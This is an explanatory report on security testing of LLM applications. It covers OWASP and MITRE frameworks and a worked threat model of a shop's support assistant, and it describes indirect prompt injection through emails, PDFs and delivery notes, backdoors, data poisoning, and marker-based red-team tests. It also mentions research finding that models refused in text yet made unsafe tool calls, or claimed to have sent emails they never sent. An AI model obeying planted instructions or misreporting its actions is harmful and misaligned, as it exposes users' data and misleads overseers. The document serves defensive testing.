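# Security testing of AI systems for injection, poisoning and vulnerable dependencies

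## What is being tested and for which flaws

Security testing of AI systems means attacking a system, or inspecting its parts, to find weaknesses before an attacker does. The systems tested are mostly applications built around a large language model (LLM), such as chatbots, coding assistants and email assistants. An LLM is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Most of the application is ordinary software, so testers need the usual methods of software security. They also need new methods for the model, because text from a stranger can change what it does and because its behaviour comes from training data that nobody has read in full.

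Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. Its documents have no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools.

### The parts of a deployed system

An AI system is a model together with the software, data, tools and settings that surround it in use. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, go further and count the monitoring and the human operators as well. For a tester, ten parts matter most:

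- The model computes a continuation of the text it receives, one fragment at a time.
- The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, which the application places ahead of each conversation and users normally do not see.
- Input channels bring in outside material: typed messages, uploaded files, emails, web pages, images.
- The document store holds material that the system searches for relevant passages to add to the model's input, a technique known as retrieval or RAG (retrieval-augmented generation).
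- Memory carries notes from one session into later ones.
- Tools let the system act, for instance by sending an email, running code or changing a database record. A system in which a model chooses and carries out such actions is an agent.
- Serving software loads the model, passes requests to it and returns the answers.
- Libraries supply ready-made code on which the serving software and the rest of the application rely.
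- Model files store the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and whatever settings and code a computer needs to load them.
- Training data supplies the examples from which the model acquired its behaviour, including any that a developer used to adjust it later.

The severity of a weakness in one part of a system depends on the other parts. Natanzi and Tang point out that a piece of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. Testers therefore want to examine the whole system, with its real tools and permissions. They look hardest at its trust boundaries, the points where material or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted part.

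### Injection, poisoning and vulnerable dependencies

Prompt injection is input that makes a model behave in ways the application's developer did not intend. The user can enter it (direct injection), or it can arrive in material the system reads (indirect injection). For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message tells the assistant to forward an invoice to an outside address. If the assistant can send mail and follows the instruction, the injection has worked, even though the user did nothing unusual. The instructions need not be visible on the screen, and as Respan notes, the current OWASP definition also covers instructions inside images and audio.

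Data poisoning changes a model's behaviour by tampering with the data it learns from. For example, if a spam filter learns from users' reports, a spammer who opens hundreds of accounts and marks spam as legitimate can gradually train the filter to let it through. A backdoor is harder to find because the model works normally unless a particular trigger sets off the trained-in behaviour.

People also use "poisoning" for tampered documents in a retrieval store, and OWASP's category is broad enough to include them. For testing, it helps to distinguish planted content from a poisoned model. Planted content is tampered material that a deployed system reads at run time. It does not change the model's weights, so removing every copy removes the cause. Deleting the bad data does not repair a poisoned model, which may need to be retrained. Natanzi and Tang similarly complain that the word "poisoning"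 alone does not identify which object someone tampered with.

A dependency is a library or other outside component that a program needs. It is vulnerable if it has a security flaw, often one already listed in a public database under a CVE number. For example, a shop's chatbot might accept PDF receipts and use a library to extract the text. If researchers publish a flaw in the library and the shop does not update it, an attacker could use a malformed file to break into the server before any text reaches the model. The shop may not know that it uses the library, since one dependency can bring in another (a transitive dependency).

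These ideas have separate histories. Public CVE records go back to 1999. *BadNets* (2017), by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, described backdoors in neural networks and warned that a customer who outsources training might receive a network that passes ordinary checks but misbehaves on chosen inputs. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023, when developers were starting to connect models to web pages and email. Agents with memory and broad permissions have since become common, so a successful injection can do much more harm.

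### Why a model has no firm line between instructions and data

The database attack Willison had in mind is SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program pastes whatever a visitor types into a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does. Parameterised queries dependably prevent this. The program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database treats the text only as a value.

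A language model has no equivalent. It receives the system prompt, the user's message, retrieved documents, tool results and the earlier conversation as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), from which it predicts the next token. A developer can label the untrusted part, but the labels are tokens too. Training can make a model much more likely to give the developer's instructions priority, but this learned tendency can fail on an input unlike those in training.

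The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this argument in December 2025. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* lists the usual defences, such as detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise instructions and marking which text is data. It argues that they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently have one. The NCSC suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused-deputy attack, a component with high privileges makes a request on behalf of an attacker with few, as ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* explains.

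The NCSC calls prompt injection a residual risk, one that careful design and operation can manage but no product can remove. The Record reports that the NCSC mentioned a possible solution whose author conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Developers can therefore restrict what a misled model is able to do, but this makes the model less useful. To check a web form for SQL injection, a tester can read the code and confirm that it uses parameterised queries throughout. A model has no equivalent code to check, so the tester has to try many inputs and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reached the attacker's goal.

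Injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking. Natanzi and Tang define a jailbreak as getting a model to violate its safety policies, whereas injection gets the model or application to treat an attacker's content as instructions. A user who talks a chatbot into giving forbidden advice has jailbroken it. An email that redirects an assistant may ask for something no safety policy forbids, such as forwarding an invoice. An attacker can also use injected text to achieve a jailbreak, so the categories overlap. They differ most in who gets hurt, because the attacker in an indirect injection is typically someone other than the user.

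Some attacks on agents fit neither definition. Willison (2026) discussed a case from August in which an automatic safety check let a coding agent start a malicious process, then blocked the agent's command to stop it. A reader objected that this was not classic prompt injection because the model had not followed malicious instructions from the website, and Willison agreed. A test that checks only whether a model obeys planted instructions would not have recorded a failure.

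### Kinds of test

OWASP's *AI security testing*, a page in the AI Exchange reference work, divides security testing of AI systems into three strategies. Conventional security testing, which the page equates with penetration testing, covers the system as software. Model performance validation runs the model on inputs with expected outputs and checks the results against acceptance criteria. AI security testing simulates attacks on the model.

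Each strategy suits one of the three classes of flaw, though not perfectly. Conventional testing is well suited to catching vulnerable dependencies, and testers use simulated attacks to find injection flaws. OWASP recommends performance validation to detect whether poisoning has permanently altered a model's behaviour. This works when the damage shows up on ordinary inputs, but a backdoored model can pass because the expected inputs are unlikely to contain the trigger.

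The everyday names for tests cut across this scheme:

- A penetration test is an attempt to break into a system within an agreed scope. For agents, OWASP extends that scope to four layers: the model's reasoning, the execution of tools, the infrastructure, and messages between agents. The term therefore covers attacks on the model as well, despite the page's own equation of "pentesting" with conventional testing.
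- A red-team exercise starts from an attacker's objective, such as stealing data, and pursues it by any permitted path over several sessions. The path may run through people. OWASP suggests testing whether a flood of approval requests wears down the staff who are supposed to review an agent's actions.
- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or attacks with a fixed scoring rule, so that people can compare models or versions.
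- A model performance check asks whether the model does its intended job, with no attacker in the picture.

A benchmark score gives little information about a particular application. OWASP tells testers to start with a collection of known attacks and then tailor it to the system. Its example is a car dealer's chatbot that a user manipulates into quoting a price. A general-purpose attack set is unlikely to cover that attack, which may matter more to the dealer than anything else in the test. OWASP also wants testers to report what they left untested and to give rates for their findings, since the same attack may fail on one run and succeed on the next. The OWASP AI Testing Guide, a separate document, describes methods in more detail.

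### The OWASP Top 10 and the dispute over first place

The best-known list of flaws to look for is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August 2026.

| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data reaching an unauthorised channel |
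| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Damaging actions that excess functions, permissions or autonomy make possible |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Compromised or substituted models, datasets, adapters and software |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampering with training, fine-tuning or retrieval data |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs, degrades service or lets someone copy the model |
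| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong but credible output that a person or program acts on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Leaks of system prompts, tool descriptions and other material not meant for users |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the similarity search behind retrieval and memory |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Model output passing unchecked into other software |

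Vulnerable dependencies fall under the supply chain entry, which covers third-party models, training data and adapters (small add-on files that modify a model) as well as conventional software, according to an SC Media article produced with OWASP. Entry numbers change between editions, so "LLM06" refers to excessive agency in the 2025 list but unbounded consumption in the 2026 list. The list treats the model as a component inside an application. A companion Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP announced in December 2025, covers models that act as agents with tools and memory.

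Earlier editions ranked the risks by a vote of practitioners. ReversingLabs reports that for the 2026 edition, the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It built classifiers to sort the records, 6,639 of which had enough detail. The vote makes up three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents one quarter, because the project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

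The two measures disagree about the top entry, prompt injection. On incident counts alone, it would not make the list, as OWASP acknowledges in the document. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the project calls this the "defense effect". Invicti takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

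Practitioners may also overrate the threat. Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, accepts OWASP's explanation but observes that the vote reflects what people worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm. Injection is the oldest and most famous flaw specific to language models, and its fame alone could have earned it votes. OWASP's treatment of misinformation gives some support to this reading. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom although the incident record placed it near the top, and the project leads concluded that the voters had underestimated it. They therefore trusted the record over the vote for misinformation, but did the opposite for injection. They may well be right, but the incident counts cannot confirm it, because strong defences and an exaggerated threat would both produce a low number.

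Classification may also explain part of the gap. Natanzi and Tang stress that real attacks combine techniques, as when an indirect injection arrives in a poisoned document and ends in the misuse of an over-privileged tool. If a classifier files such an incident under its outcome, it counts as excessive agency or data disclosure rather than injection. Invicti finds that the vote and the record agree most clearly on excessive agency. But Larry Maccherone, a software executive, criticized that ranking, telling ReversingLabs that reducing an AI system's agency also limits its ability to find and close its own security gaps.

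This argument is hard to separate from commercial interests. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is…*, notes that Steve Wilson, who co-led the project, is an executive at the security company Exabeam, and several of the firms that comment on the list sell defences or tests. Still, the advice OWASP draws from the ranking does not depend on injection being common. OWASP tells developers to assume that someone will eventually fool the model and to limit what a fooled model can reach. Injection's first place on the list is best taken as a measure of expert concern. Testers have to measure how often injection succeeds against each system.

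## Mapping the components and the routes into the model

Testers need to know where an attacker could start before they can measure how often an attack succeeds. They find these starting points through threat modelling, in which they work out what in the system is worth attacking, how material moves through it and who can put material in, then turn the answers into tests. OWASP tells testers to do this before they attack an agent, and to list its tools, data sources, trust boundaries and every surface that takes outside input. Those inputs include retrieved documents, tool results and messages from other agents, as well as whatever the user types.

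Many security teams use STRIDE, a method two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The tester draws a diagram of the system and asks which of the six apply to each element. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) builds on a STRIDE analysis of a healthcare system with eight trust boundaries. The analysis treated every flow across a boundary as a possible attack path and every flow inside a boundary as secure. This shortens the list of paths to examine, but testers can miss a route into a language model that lies inside a boundary.

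### An example: a shop's support assistant

Suppose an online shop for bicycle parts uses an AI assistant to answer support tickets. Customers write through a web form or by email, often with a photo or PDF attached. The assistant can search the shop's help documents, look up orders and send email. It replies without waiting for approval, though staff can read the replies later on a web dashboard. After each ticket it saves a short case note, which goes into the model's input the next time that customer writes.

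The shop runs the model on its own servers. Its developers took an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from a public hub, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on old tickets that staff had marked as well handled. They repeat this twice a year with newer tickets. The serving software is open source, and the order tool is an add-on from the company that supplies the shop's sales software.

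The tester starts with the assets, the things worth protecting. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2), sorts attackers' goals against generative AI into four groups: making the system unavailable, making it produce what the attacker wants, obtaining private information, and getting round the owner's restrictions on use. For the shop, the private information is mostly customers' addresses and order histories. Its other assets include its email account, because a fraudulent message from it would look genuine, the keys the tools use to log in, and the accuracy of the answers, since a false promise of a refund could cost money.

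Next, the tester follows one ticket through the system:

1. The ticket software stores the message, and a library extracts the text from any attachment.
2. The application assembles the model's input from the system prompt, descriptions of the tools, the customer's case notes and the ticket.
3. The model requests a search of the help documents. Staff wrote some of these. Others are product manuals, which a nightly job copies from a folder where suppliers upload them.
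4. The model calls the order tool with an order number. The result includes the items, the address and any delivery note that the customer typed at checkout.
5. The model writes a reply and calls the email tool with a recipient's address.
6. The application copies the reply to the dashboard and saves a case note.

Material crosses an obvious trust boundary when a customer submits a ticket, a supplier uploads a manual or the developers download a model. The boundary that the delivery note crosses is harder to spot. The note comes from the shop's own database, so a diagram based on the network might put it in the same zone as the model and treat it as safe, even though a stranger wrote it. The tester therefore needs to ask who wrote each piece of text, as well as where the system keeps it.

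*Know Thy Enemy* (2026) takes a similar approach using dataflow analysis, which traces how values move through a program. It follows outside content through an application's components to where it enters the model's input. The routes converge on four kinds of context: the user's content, external data, a mixture of the two, and an empty context where the injected text arrives alone. This helps a tester group similar routes, but they are not interchangeable, because a PDF passes through a parser and perhaps a filter that a delivery note does not.

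Another boundary lies between the model and its tools. Like OWASP, Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating the model as untrusted, so the email tool should check the model's requests as it would check a stranger's. The dashboard should also treat the model's replies as untrusted, because code in a reply could run in a staff member's browser if the dashboard displays it without sanitizing it. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* that earlier surveys often treat the model as the final target, when it can also pass an attack on to ordinary web software.

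The shop's system has more outside inputs than its developers might expect, including the ticket's subject line, the sender's display name, attachments, supplier manuals, delivery notes and the order tool's description of itself. Case notes also count because they summarise what customers wrote. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) adds routes that a diagram of a single conversation would leave out, such as feedback buttons, usage data, the channel for model updates and the registry that stores the models.

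One input can also need two entries, because the same ticket form can carry both direct and indirect injection. Instructions that a customer types into a ticket are direct injection, since the customer is the assistant's user. If an honest customer forwards a suspicious email and asks whether it is real, instructions in the forwarded part are indirect injection, and the customer may be the victim.

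### From components to tests

The tester can now give each component a row in a table. The most important column lists who can write to that component, because write access determines which attacks are realistic.

| Component | Who can write to it | Flaw class | Test that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets and attachments | Anyone with an email address | Direct injection; indirect injection in forwarded text | Submit tickets with harmless test instructions and watch what the assistant does |
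| Attachment reader | The library's maintainers; anyone can send it a file | Vulnerable dependency | Identify the exact version and check it for known flaws |
| Help documents | Staff and suppliers | Planted content, including indirect injection | Add a test document through the suppliers' folder; check whether the search returns it and whether the model acts on it |
| Case notes | The assistant, using customers' words | Planted content | Check whether text from one ticket changes how the assistant handles a later one |
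| Order tool | The add-on's supplier; customers, through delivery notes | Indirect injection; excess permissions | Put test text in a delivery note; ask the tool directly for another customer's order |
| Email tool | The shop's developers; the model supplies the address and text | Excess permissions | Send requests to the tool without the model and check that it refuses unapproved recipients |
| System prompt | The shop's developers | Rules that injection can override | Confirm that software also enforces every access rule in the prompt |
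| Fine-tuning data | Customers, through old tickets; staff, through their marks | Data poisoning | Trace the examples to their origin and look for tampering |
| Model files | The uploader and the hub's operator | Backdoor; malicious code in a file | Confirm the files' origin, inspect them before loading, then test the model's behaviour |
| Serving software and libraries | Their maintainers | Vulnerable dependency | List what is running, including transitive dependencies, and check it for known flaws |
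| Staff dashboard | The model, through its replies | Conventional web flaw | Check that the page displays replies as plain text |

Singh and colleagues offer a way to record such findings alongside ordinary ones. They match the 2025 OWASP list to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of the underlying mistakes that make software vulnerable. Prompt injection has its own entry, CWE-1427, and also corresponds to older entries such as SQL injection. Misinformation has no direct equivalent, because it comes from the way a model generates text.

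OWASP wants testers to confirm that each control works in normal use before they attack it. If the order tool returns any order to anyone who asks, a successful injection test reveals little about injection, because the control fails even without an attack.

### What an attacker could plausibly reach

A map with every conceivable attack on it is too large to test, so the tester has to say what each attacker can do at the start. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four capabilities, all of which someone has in the shop's case:

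- Query access means sending input to the model. Every customer has it, and it is enough for direct injection.
- Resource control means changing material that the system reads at run time. Suppliers have it through their manuals and customers through delivery notes. It makes indirect injection possible.
- Training data control means adding or altering some of the examples from which the model learns. Customers may gain it months after they write, when the developers fine-tune on old tickets.
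- Model control means changing the model's parameters. The person who uploaded the model to the hub had it, and could have used it to install a backdoor.

NIST also classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows, from white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything including the weights, to black-box attacks, where the attacker knows almost nothing. The shop's attackers fall somewhere in between, because its fine-tuned weights are private but anyone can download the original model and practise on it.

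Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, classify attackers as outsiders, insiders, intermediaries in the supply chain, and end users with legitimate accounts. They separate two activities on their map whenever the likely attackers, the exposed material or the means of access differ enough to matter. By this rule, fine-tuning on written examples and training on people's preferences need separate entries, because different people could corrupt each. They fault NIST's taxonomy for combining such steps into a single training phase. If the shop began training its model on staff ratings of replies, a dishonest rater would be a new attacker and the table would need a new row. Batzolis and colleagues derived their model from earlier literature and call the rule a heuristic. The rule can help a tester notice a missing row,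 but it gives no evidence about which rows attackers exploit.

The tester then combines capabilities and permissions into statements that a test could refute. For example, if the order tool accepts any order number and the email tool accepts any recipient, anyone with an email address may be able to obtain another customer's home address, because they can put text into the model's input. The tester should also write down what the test assumes is out of reach, such as the hub operator's own servers, so that the shop can dispute those assumptions.

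### Following an attack through MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) helps show how an attacker would move from one component to another, which a table of components does not. MITRE is a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, and ATLAS is its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The July 2026 version groups techniques under 16 tactics, which are an attacker's aims during an operation, such as gaining access or stealing data. Many entries link to ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks.

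Four of the tactics describe one possible attack on the shop. A ticket gives the attacker initial access, a case note provides persistence (a lasting foothold), the order tool allows collection of data, and the email tool allows exfiltration (removal of that data). Each step can be tested, and a defence at any of them could stop the attack. In February, MITRE (2026) used ATLAS this way on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, to find chokepoints, the techniques attackers rely on. The email tool looks like a chokepoint for the shop, since limiting its recipients would block several routes for theft. That limit would not stop an attacker who writes in as a customer, because customers are permitted recipients, so the order tool also has to check that an order belongs to the person asking.

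ATLAS also labels each technique by the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains that "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting. "Demonstrated" and "Realized" rank above it, and "Realized" is reserved for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. A tester with a week might reasonably start with the "Realized" techniques. Still, the label describes what has happened somewhere, and the chance of success against this assistant could be much higher or lower than the label suggests.

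The catalogue changes quickly, so a test report that relies on ATLAS should name the version. ATLAS had 15 tactics in September 2025, and MITRE added lateral movement (spreading from one system to another) the following month. MITRE (2026) reported in May that a project to extend ATLAS had contributed to more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and that releases had become monthly. Batzolis and colleagues also point out that ATLAS leaves out decommissioning, or retiring a system. A tester who worked only from its tactics could overlook an old copy of the shop's document index that still answers searches.

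### The OWASP AI Testing Guide and the four layers of an agent

For individual tests, the tester can turn to the OWASP AI Testing Guide. OWASP released version 1.0 in November 2025, according to Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. OWASP still classes it as an incubator project, its category for work at an early stage. The guide has a chapter on threat modelling, followed by test cases in four layers. OWASP's repository contains 32 cases:

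| Layer | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, sensitive data leaks, limits on agents' behaviour |
| Model | 7 | Evasion attacks, runtime model poisoning, poisoned training sets |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Supply chain tampering, plugin boundary violations, fine-tuning poisoning |
| Data | 5 | Training data exposure, runtime exfiltration, harmful content in data |

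Some secondary pages give a different total for the test cases in the OWASP AI Testing Guide. The total is 44 in mastepanoski's *owasp-ai-testing*, a set of instructions that lets AI agents apply the guide. A buyer who wants to know what a testing firm did should ask for the test case identifiers, such as AITG-APP-02 for indirect injection.

A team that ran only the data layer could miss the tests for poisoning. Poisoned training sets come under the model layer and fine-tuning poisoning under infrastructure, and none of the five data cases has poisoning in its title. No title mentions checking libraries for known flaws, although supply chain tampering is close. Several cases, including those on hallucinations, biased content and users' over-reliance on AI, have little to do with attackers. The shop might care about these, but good results on them would not make it more secure.

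The AI Exchange divides a system differently, into four layers for penetration tests of agents: reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure and communication between agents. Tool execution tests include attempts to alter a tool's parameters or bypass its checks. Infrastructure tests cover stored credentials and whether an agent under attack can suppress or change its own logs. This scheme suits the shop's order and email tools well because the tester has to examine them separately from the model.

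However, the four agent layers do not include training data. A penetration tester could cover all four without examining the tickets used for fine-tuning. The Testing Guide has cases for poisoned training, but none of its titles mentions messages between agents. The shop has only one agent, so its tester can mark that layer as not applicable. The tester would need to change this entry if the shop added a second agent to approve refunds.

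### Coverage and untested routes

OWASP asks testers to set minimum coverage before they begin: which layers they will test, how deeply, and with how large a set of attacks. For retrieval, they should also name the document sources and access boundaries. Agreeing on this early makes it harder for a team to lower its standard for a complete test later to match the work it had time to do.

Suppose the shop cannot provide a safe copy of the suppliers' folder, so the tester leaves it out. A report that lists only successful attacks would look the same whether the folder had passed or was never tested. OWASP therefore treats an untested ingestion path as "a finding, not an assumption of safety". The tester should name the folder in the report, explain why it was not tested and describe what a supplier could do if the route were open. The shop can then arrange a test, disconnect the folder or knowingly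 accept the risk.

Such a finding does not mean the folder is vulnerable, and it has no attack success rate. Its seriousness depends on who can write to the folder and what the assistant can do with the contents. A coverage report also omits anything missing from the map, so if nobody noticed the delivery notes, they will not appear even as a gap. The tester can reduce this risk by comparing the map with logs from the running system and looking for text or tool calls that the map does not account for.

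### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to deal with many of the same threats. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

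The article does not mention prompt injection, though its general duty to resist manipulation seems broad enough to include it. It also does not prescribe a test or an acceptable attack success rate. The Act reserves the high-risk category for certain regulated products and for areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, so the bicycle shop's assistant would probably not qualify, but a similar one that screened job applicants probably would.

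These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* says they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. The EU postponed them in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus amendment, partly because the technical standards were late. A developer who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply. In an October 2026 update of *AI Act* (2025), European Parliament Research reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one such standard, on quality management. Developers therefore have no harmonised standard yet for showing that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

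## Testing whether planted instructions change what the system does

To test for prompt injection, a tester puts instructions into material the system reads and records whether the system acts on them. OWASP's AI Exchange sets out a nine-step procedure for testing both direct and indirect injection.

### Choosing and tailoring the attacks

The tester first collects known attacks from a public repository or a testing tool's library. The tester then checks that the collection covers the main strategies and removes any attack whose success the owner would accept. For example, the bicycle shop might not mind if a customer gets its assistant to write a rude poem that only that customer will see. OWASP advises keeping the removed attacks in case the owner's tolerance changes, as the shop's probably would if it began to publish the assistant's answers.

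In the second step, the tester tailors the attacks to the system by asking which confidential data could leak, which statements would be unacceptable in this setting, and which actions an attacker could misuse. For the shop, most of the answers are in the list of assets. OWASP calls this tailoring a creative process and warns that it takes thorough analysis for agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict.

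### Pairing each input with a way to detect success

The third step pairs each attack with a detection, a rule for deciding whether the attack worked. This lets the tester run hundreds of attacks without reading every reply. In the first of OWASP's two examples, which is much weaker than the second, the tester asks for a person's phone number and checks the reply for any series of digits. In the shop, that rule would flag every reply containing an order number and miss a phone number written out in words.

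The second example hides a request for a database password in a support ticket. The detection checks whether the assistant calls the tool that retrieves the password and then uses any tool that sends data outside. It works however the assistant phrases its reply. OWASP says that detecting downstream effects like these is typically more effective than scanning the model's output. Some harms, such as misleading advice, appear only in the text, so a person or a second model has to judge it.

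Experimental evidence also supports watching a system's actions. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models matched versions of the same harmful requests, some as plain chat and some with tools available. They wrote 20 rules for checking each tool call, for example for a missing required approval. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call when the model had tools.

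The harmful requests came directly from the user, so these figures are not injection success rates. The tool versions also named specific tools, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Still, the figures are a good reason not to infer from a chat test that an agent will act safely.

In that experiment, the refusal and the unsafe call came from separate runs, but both can occur in a single response. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found models that refused in text while still calling the tool, and concluded that a written refusal does not prove that the model didn't call the tool. Conversely, a model may claim to have sent an email that it never sent, and a detector that reads only the reply would wrongly record a successful attack.

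*Indirect Web Pwn Strategy* describes a test in Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, in which an agent visits a generated web page that contains hidden instructions. If the attack's goal is to leak data, a server records whether the agent contacts a tracked address. For other goals, a language model grades the agent's response. Promptfoo's developers describe these graders as highly accurate but not fully deterministic.

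The server's record is more dependable, but it covers only requests to the tracked address and would miss data that the agent leaked by email. The test also fails an agent for any request to that address, so the tester has to check whether the request contained anything confidential.

### Using the real route and the real configuration

The attack should reach the model the way real content does. OWASP tells testers to send inputs to the application's interface instead of directly to the model, so that the test includes any filters. The fourth step applies this to indirect injection by having the tester feed attacks into whatever mechanism adds outside material to the model's input. This may require a special test interface that lets the text follow the normal route.

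For the shop, testing an attack in a PDF means attaching a PDF to a ticket, because pasting the same words into the web form would test a different route. The library that extracts the PDF's text might drop part of it or pick up text that a person viewing the page would not see. Document stores need further tests, covered later.

In the fifth step, the tester varies the attacks' wording and format, since a filter may recognise only the published version. OWASP describes this as essentially a test of the detection mechanisms. OWASP gives little weight to a good result because attackers can use the same tools to produce variations. Passing the test mainly shows that the system can stop users who are just playing around. Where an attack could do serious harm, OWASP expects the system to withstand a determined attacker.

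The sixth step is to run everything several times. The next section covers how to choose the number of runs statistically. The model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings should all match production. If the tester switches off the email tool for safety, for example, they cannot find out whether a ticket can make the assistant email a stranger.

### Judging the results and testing again

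In the seventh step, the tester judges how much harm each successful attack would do, which a later section covers in detail. In the eighth, the system fails only if the owner cannot accept that harm given how likely the attack is. OWASP says to assume that attackers know every attack in the set, so the likelihood is high if they can type into the system directly. For indirect injection, the likelihood depends on whether they can get their text into the data unnoticed.

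Anyone who places an order can write a delivery note, so the shop should treat that route much like direct access. An attack through the suppliers' folder is less likely because fewer people can write to it. OWASP adds that testers should not dismiss a severe outcome just because it seldom occurred in the test.

An alert can also change the verdict if staff would respond in time to limit the damage, which depends on the action. They might be able to cancel a wrongly approved refund before the bank pays it, but they cannot recall an email that has already disclosed a home address.

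The ninth step is to rerun the test regularly, and at least before each deployment, with updated attacks and detections. The shop would, for example, rerun it for each twice-yearly fine-tuning and whenever it changes the system prompt or adds a tool.

### An example with a harmless marker

Suppose the tester wants to know whether a delivery note can make the shop's assistant send an email. The tester works on a copy of the system with the production settings but invented customers, and creates a marker, a random code that appears nowhere else in the system.

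The tester places an order under one of the invented names. In the delivery note, the tester writes an ordinary remark about the parcel, then asks the assistant to email the marker to a mailbox the tester controls. The tester then opens a ticket as that customer and asks when the parcel will arrive. Nothing in the question calls for the extra email, so if the assistant sends it, the note is almost certainly the cause.

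During each run, the tester logs the model's complete input, every tool call with its arguments and result, the mail server's record, the reply to the customer and the new case note. The log should also identify the model version and settings. A single run can show several of these outcomes:

| What the logs show | How to count it |
|---|---|
| The marker never reached the model's input | No result for the model. A filter may have blocked the note, or the order tool may not have returned it. |
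| The model read the note, answered the customer and made no attempt to email the marker | Pass for this run |
| The model tried to email the marker, but the email tool refused | The injection misled the model, and the permission check stopped the action. Record both. |
| The email tool sent the marker to the test mailbox | Failure, whatever the reply says |
| The reply quotes the marker while warning the customer about the note | Not a failure, though a search for the marker in replies would count it as one |
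| The marker appears in the case note | Needs a follow-up test, since the text may affect the customer's next ticket |

The test copy must not send mail to real people. The tester should block such mail at the mail server, after the email tool has handled the request. A block inside the email tool would make the shop's permissions look stricter than they are.

It also helps to run the same ticket with a delivery note that contains the marker but no request. If this produces a "failure", something is wrong with the detection or the setup.

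Testing with a harmless marker could overstate the danger, because a model might send a meaningless code but refuse to send someone's address. Once the marker test works, the tester can repeat it with an invented customer's address as the target, which makes the goal realistic without exposing anyone.

### Testing tool permissions without the model

OWASP tells testers to check tool permissions separately by bypassing the model and sending requests straight to the access-control layer, the software that decides whether to allow a tool call. In the shop, the tester would use one invented customer's session to request another customer's order from the order tool, and would ask the email tool to write to an unapproved address; both tools should refuse.

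This test can be much more thorough than an injection test. The access-control layer is ordinary software that should return the same result for the same request every time, so the tester can try every type of request for every type of user. An injection test covers only the calls the model happens to make. If the order tool returns another customer's order, the shop has a flaw even if every injection attempt so far has failed, because a later one may succeed.

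The NCSC advises designers to assume that injection could do as much harm as giving an attacker direct access to the system's tools. It therefore recommends relying more on deterministic safeguards outside the model. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* likewise recommends that downstream systems check every request, and Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, a guide for app developers, adds that these systems need their own authentication.

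The tester should also check how the order tool gets the customer's identity. If the model supplies the customer's name in its request, an injected instruction could make it supply a different name. The application should take the identity from the customer's login and pass it to the tool without letting the model change it. Tickets that arrive by email have no login, and a sender's address is sometimes forged, so the shop might need another check before it discloses an order.

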